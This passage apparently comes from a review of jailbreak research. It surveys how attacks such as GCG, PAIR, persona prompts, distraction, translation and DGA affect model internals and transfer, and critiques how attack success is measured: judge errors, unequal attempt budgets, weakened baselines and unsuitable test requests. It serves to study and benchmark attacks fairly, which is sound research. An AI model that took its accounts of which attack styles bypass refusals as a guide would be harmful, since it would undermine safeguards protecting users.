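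Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift with a persona prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Without the persona, the model's attention was highest on the words describing a request for fake reviews, and adding the persona moved it to words about the character's style. They use this shift to explain why persona prompts work, but they illustrate it with only one request.

By these measures, loss of attention also occurs in attacks that don't rely on distraction. Hu and colleagues overstate this when they call it universal, because they studied three kinds of attack in detail and none was a distraction attack. The clearest evidence of how distraction affects a model internally comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, which found that longer harmless reasoning weakened a refusal signal.

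It is also uncertain whether the loss of attention causes the jailbreak. Hu and colleagues tried to counteract it by sharpening attention, which concentrates it on the tokens that already have the highest scores. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its share becomes

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

and a lower temperature $T$ makes the differences larger. Suppose there are only two tokens, one from the request with a score of 1 and one from the surrounding text with a score of 2. At $T=1$ the request receives 27% of the attention. At $T=0.5$ it receives only 12%, so sharpening can reduce attention to the request even further.

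The defense still cut the success rate of previously successful jailbreaks from 100% to an average of 51%, with only a small loss of answer quality. Hu and colleagues explain that it can make the model either focus on the request and refuse, or focus on the surrounding text and fail to give a relevant harmful answer. Because of the second possibility, the defense's success does not confirm that it prevents jailbreaks by restoring attention to the request.

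### Shared representations and transfer

Attacks can also have similar effects on different models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families:

$$33 \times 313 = 10{,}329 \text{ inputs}$$

Each model answered every input ten times. The researchers rated an attack's strength on one model by its average harmfulness score, and counted it as successful on another if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or more out of 1.

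The models were compared on 10,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt has two lists, one per model, of the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If 50 prompts appear in both lists, the overlap is 50 out of 150 different prompts, or about 0.33.

When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Results were mixed for less similar models. The paper reports 380 pairs of models, but it counts each pair once in each direction, so there are 190 different pairs.

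In three further experiments, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers. The models became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred between them more often. This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation of why their GCG suffixes transferred from Vicuna to GPT models.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in models' representations, not just gaps in safety training. The two explanations are compatible, because safety training may generalize similarly in models that represent text similarly, leaving the same gaps. The main analysis pools all 33 strategies, so it doesn't show whether personas transfer for a different reason than suffixes do.

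### Detecting jailbreaks from internal activity

If jailbreaks leave traces inside a model, a developer could use those traces to detect jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight models. The classifiers reliably distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts, often from the early layers.

This result does not show how the jailbreaks work. Three of the eight models were base models without safety training, so they had no trained refusals for an attack to suppress. Most of the examples were personas, role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, which are often written in a distinctive style, and the classifiers may have recognized only that style.

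Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to skip the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety behavior removed, using 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention parts stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 normal answers. Jailbreaks that produced incoherent answers counted as stopped, so the model did not necessarily refuse them.

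Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that such prompts reinforce the character throughout the text. But these prompts also made up much of the test set, so the result does not show that personas are harder to stop than other attacks. The researchers did not test GCG or PAIR, and their classifiers might miss attacks that look less like the training examples.

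### Where might detail-based attacks fit?

None of these studies tested a detail-based attack. The closest attack they tested is probably persuasion, which also uses ordinary language and gives the model a reason to answer. If detail-based attacks work similarly, they may sometimes keep the model from detecting the harm, instead of only suppressing refusal. DGA's high filter pass rates fit this possibility, but they are based on the model's judgments, not its activations.

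Another possibility is that DGA's effect comes from asking the model to explain an activity. In the scenario experiment, wording that asked for analysis was enough to change the response without any generated details.

Attention would be harder to interpret for the signs version of DGA, because Hu and colleagues' measure requires a passage that states the harmful request, and this version never names the activity.

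A more direct test would measure harmfulness and refusal separately for the same DGA request with and without its details. If the details lower the harmfulness signal, they help hide the request's purpose. If they leave that signal unchanged and only weaken refusal, DGA is more like the older attacks than its ordinary appearance suggests.

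## When does a comparison with baseline attacks mislead?

A comparison misleads when the attacks in a table differ in more than their method. One attack may have had more tries than another, or the judge may misgrade its answers more often. Some of these differences change a result by a few percentage points, while others reverse the ranking.

### Judges that accept empty answers

The simplest judge searches each response for refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. In the bookshop example, it would count the answer "That novel has a memorable ending" as a success, although the customer would have learned nothing.

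In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a real case. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that also rates how useful an answer is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

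"Refused" is 1 or 0. The judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5, and a refusal scores 0.

Five people rated 1,361 responses so that the researchers could compare several judges with human opinion. In the table, bias is a judge's average score minus the human average. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse).

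| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overrated the attacks by different amounts, so it ranked them partly backwards.

Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. PAP and PAIR were among the exceptions and did well even under the stricter judge.

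Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter within one study. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests. The table gives average success rates for four of the attacks under three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B prompted with StrongREJECT's instructions.

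| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Of 50 Vicuna answers checked, 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier scores translation much higher than Qwen3 does and DeepInception much lower, so the difference between them isn't just strictness.

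Qwen3's ranking could still be wrong. The researchers compared its verdicts with human judgment only informally, and in a separate experiment that didn't include these attacks. Qwen3 also wrote PAP's requests and guided PAIR's search.

### What the judge sees

Xiao and colleagues report that their judge, which is given both the request and the response, was more reliable than judges given only the response. The choice of judge made a large difference to their results, as described earlier.

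DGA's developers used the response-only judge described earlier. Its instructions list OpenAI's usage policies, which cover topics from weapons to gambling and plagiarism. The judge isn't given the request, so it can't detect when an answer has drifted to a milder topic. If some attacks cause more drift than others, the comparison will be biased in their favor.

### Errors that differ between attacks

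Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect of judge errors with a formula. If an attack truly succeeds at rate $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. They use an example with two models, but the arithmetic is the same for two attacks. Suppose both attacks truly succeed 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers to each. For the first attack it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second the two figures are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second attack appears 14 points better, although the attacks are equally good and the judge is equally accurate on both.

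Human labels suggest that real judges make different errors on different attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to five attacks, all flagged as harmful by StrongREJECT's smaller, fine-tuned judge. Only 1,437 of the labels, or 22%, marked the response as harmful. (The paper's text gives 78%, but it has swapped the two percentages.) In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends many slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate at first but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

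The title refers to four other judges, which did little better than chance on a balanced part of this sample. The sample leaves out the obvious refusals that the first judge had already rejected, so this result doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses. But attack success rates count the flagged responses, so errors among them matter a great deal.

The 22% seems to conflict with StrongREJECT's almost perfect average in Souly and colleagues' test. The number of attempts probably explains part of the difference. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and with that many answers to check, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will flag many harmless ones as harmful.

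Judges can also miss harmful answers, as the one in the persona modulation study did about a third of the time. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) added harmless framing to harmful text without changing the text itself. This reversed the verdicts of general-purpose models used as judges 57% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge and the framing. A single refusal sentence at the start was often enough. A comparison might therefore unfairly favor an attack that uses prefix injection, because its answers open with an affirmative phrase, while a baseline's equally harmful answers may open with a disclaimer.

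### Different numbers of attempts

If an attack has a chance $p$ of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack with a 10% chance of success per try has a $1-0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. A new attack given 20 tries could therefore appear far better than an equally effective baseline given only one.

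The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If the 10% instead means that one request in ten always succeeds and the others never do, 20 tries still give 10%. Real test sets lie between these two cases, so researchers can't reliably convert a rate for one number of tries into a rate for another. They have to run both attacks with the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that counted many more answers for one attack than for the other. Generation Exploitation, a method that changes a model's sampling settings, scored 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, and GCG scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation's score was based on a choice from 392 answers per request, while GCG's was based on a single answer, produced with its final suffix. GCG's search had produced a suffix at each of 500 steps, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a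 fairer test would have used 392 of those suffixes.

Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, using Vicuna and the Qwen3 judge:

| Budget | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (1 answer) | 64% (up to 25 answers) |
| Revised | 66% (5 answers) | 16% (up to 5 answers) |

The revised budget also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, a researcher could have chosen the budget to favor either attack.

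Repeating plain requests also makes them more likely to succeed. According to the Qwen3 judge, Llama 2 7B answered none of the 50 plain requests harmfully on a single try, but answered 50% of them harmfully after 100 tries per request at a common default setting. One of the researchers read the answers informally, estimated the rate at about 42%, and largely agreed with the successes Qwen3 had counted.

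Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of the target model's answers as successful jailbreaks. After 90 tries, the limit in PAIR's original study, the attack would appear to succeed on about 60% of requests.

DGA's main comparison avoids this problem, because every attack sent one message per request.

### Weakened versions of older attacks

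A baseline can do badly because the researchers ran a weaker version of it. DGA's comparison, for example, uses a fixed developer-mode prompt to stand in for AutoDAN. DGA's developers did not run AutoDAN's search because they were testing only single messages. That restriction is reasonable, and they label the baseline "Developer Mode Attack", but the prompt's 10% average success rate is weak evidence of how well AutoDAN works. When Nguyen and colleagues ran AutoDAN's search on the models in their own study, it succeeded on 64% of requests with Vicuna, 46% with Qwen3 8B and none with Llama 2.

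Even a complete version of an attack can do badly at the wrong settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral 7B at nine settings. The best setting succeeded 69% of the time and the average was 39.7%. They measure the gap as a share of the best result:

$$\frac{69-39.7}{69} \approx 0.425$$

The best of 36 settings for another attack, which teaches the model a made-up code, reached 81% on the same model, about five times the average. Researchers usually tune their own attack but take a baseline's settings from its paper or published code, so the new attack may score near its best and the baseline nearer its average. The nine PAIR settings also succeeded on different requests. At least one worked on 88% of the requests, so trying several settings is stronger than using any single one.

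### Figures copied from other papers

Rerunning every baseline is expensive, so researchers sometimes copy results from earlier papers. Xiao and colleagues reran GPTFuzzer but took their figures for GCG and PAIR from Chao and colleagues' PAIR paper, and those for DeepInception from the paper that introduced it. They clearly mark the copied figures and acknowledge that PAIR is not directly comparable with their attack because PAIR needed an average of 20 queries per request.

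The copied figures come from other judges, even though Xiao and colleagues consider their own judge more reliable than earlier ones. Copied figures can also go out of date. The table gives PAIR 62% on GPT-4, but the July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper gives 48%. For GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat, the table gives 54%, while the figure from the PAIR paper described earlier is 2%. The revision used 100 requests instead of 50, so the changes don't necessarily mean the first figures were wrong, but they do show that a single copied figure is weak evidence of how often an attack succeeds.

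The copied result for DeepInception on GPT-4 is 11.2%, but the DeepInception paper's headline figure for the same model is 41.6%. The 41.6% appears to be the harmfulness score discussed earlier. That score can't fall below 20%, so the 11.2% must measure something else.

In this case, the copied figures made the distraction attack look weaker than the newer figures would. With the copied figures, PAIR beat it by 24 points on GPT-4, and GCG beat it by 25 points on Llama 2 with a safety instruction. With the newer figures, PAIR's lead would shrink to 10 points, and GCG would fall behind the distraction attack.

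### Requests that models don't refuse

A test set can include requests that the model would have answered without an attack. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked several common test sets and found that some requests were harmless, such as a question about treating high blood pressure. Others were harmful but too mild for a model to refuse reliably, or could be answered harmlessly, such as a question about whether giving someone a false alibi is illegal.

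| Test set | Requests | Removed or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakStudy (Liu and colleagues' survey) | 40 | 32.5% |
| SafeBench | 500 | 37.6% |
| QuestionSet (Shen and colleagues' survey) | 390 | 43.3% |
| BeaverTails | 700 | 55.7% |

Two of these sets come from the early template surveys described above. The surveys' published averages also included categories that the models answered freely. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' judgment, because they removed whole categories and decided which remaining requests were harmful enough to keep.

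Unsuitable requests, such as those a model answers without any attack, raise an attack's success rate and can make its advantage over a baseline look smaller. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 requests with no attack. If a new attack succeeds on 30 of the other 60 and a baseline on 15, their overall success rates are 70% and 55%. On the 60 requests the model would otherwise refuse, the rates are 50% and 25%.

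These comparisons can also mislead readers about which topics are most vulnerable to jailbreaks. One large study reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often on political requests, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

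Zhang and colleagues did not check the three sets used to test DGA. Souly and colleagues found faults in two of them. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so they are more like one repeated test than 24 separate ones. MaliciousInstruct includes a question about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. This probably affects the DGA comparison little, since the study's filter let through only 1.54% of the plain MaliciousInstruct requests.

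### Small samples and misprints

Even a perfectly fair test gives a somewhat different result with different requests. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 61 of 100 requests, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 71%. With 313 requests, the size of the StrongREJECT set, the margin is at most 5.5 points.

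Many published differences are smaller than this. Xiao and colleagues' attack beat GPTFuzzer on GPT-4 by 38% to 32%, a difference of three requests out of 50. On AdvBench, the past-tense attack did better than DGA's story version on three OpenAI models, but the gaps on GPT-5 and o4-mini were only 3 and 4 points. With 520 requests, the margin for a difference between two such rates is between 5 and 6 points if the results are independent. Only the 24-point gap on o3 is clearly too large to be due to chance.

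Attacks that involve a search also vary because repeating the search can produce a better or worse text. With one set of example templates, Xiao and colleagues' attack averaged 57.3% on LLaMA-2 with a spread of 13.9 points between runs. The formula above doesn't include this variation.

Readers can also catch misprints with simple arithmetic. An attack can't succeed behind a filter more often than it passes the filter. But for DGA's signs version on Seed-1.6, a model from ByteDance, the results table lists a 99% pass rate and a 100% success rate with the filter. The average printed below the success rate, 90.91%, is correct only if that rate is 99%, so the 100% is probably a typo. It doesn't affect the conclusions.

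### Do large gaps survive these faults?

Most of these faults are arguably too small to matter when a new attack wins by a wide margin. On MaliciousInstruct, DGA's signs version averaged 95% and CodeAttack, the best baseline, averaged 61%. Sampling error can't explain this 34-point gap, because the margin of error for such a difference would be about 10 points even on a single model with 100 requests. A few unsuitable requests or a misprint couldn't explain it either, nor could the number of tries, since both attacks had one.

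Judge error is harder to rule out. Suppose that DGA truly succeeded only 61% of the time, like CodeAttack, and that the judge caught every harmful answer. To reach 95%, it would also have had to flag about 88% of DGA's harmless answers:

$$\frac{0.953-0.613}{1-0.613}\approx 0.88$$

That would be a very poor result for a GPT-4 judge, so DGA probably does have a real advantage over CodeAttack under these conditions. But a judge could do that badly if it is given only the response and counts as a success anything that someone could misuse. The refusal-phrase judge gave translation attacks 96% and the Qwen3 judge gave them 2.7%, a much larger difference than 34 points. Unequal budgets can have effects of a similar size, as the reversal between DeepInception and rewriting shows.

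A large gap also can't make up for a baseline that is missing or weakened. DGA's 85-point lead over the developer-mode prompt doesn't show how DGA would compare with AutoDAN's full search, or with the persona and distraction attacks that the study left out. It also doesn't show which part of DGA is responsible, since the study included no ablation.

### What a fair comparison requires

Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues and the other critics recommend similar remedies. Together with the cases above, they suggest these conditions:

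- The test requests are ones that the target model normally refuses, without near-duplicates. The table includes plain requests, repeated as often as the attacks.
- Every attack has the same limit on queries to the target, and the researchers report results for several limits. They list the use of auxiliary models separately, because equal numbers of queries can still require very different amounts of computing.
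- The researchers run each baseline themselves, on the same version of the target and in the form its developers intended. They tune it as carefully as the new attack and report its average as well as its best setting.
- One judge scores everything. It sees the request and the response, and it did not guide any of the attacks.
- People label a sample of answers from each attack, including some that the judge rejected, so that the researchers can report its precision and recall for each attack separately.
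- The results come with margins of error, and the researchers repeat any search several times.

Meeting all of these conditions would be expensive, but the human labels are relatively cheap. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for five ratings of each of 1,361 responses. At that price, labelling 50 flagged answers for each of the eight baselines and two versions of DGA would cost about $920. If DGA truly succeeded only as often as CodeAttack, about a third of its flagged answers would be harmless, and a sample of 50 would be large enough to show this.
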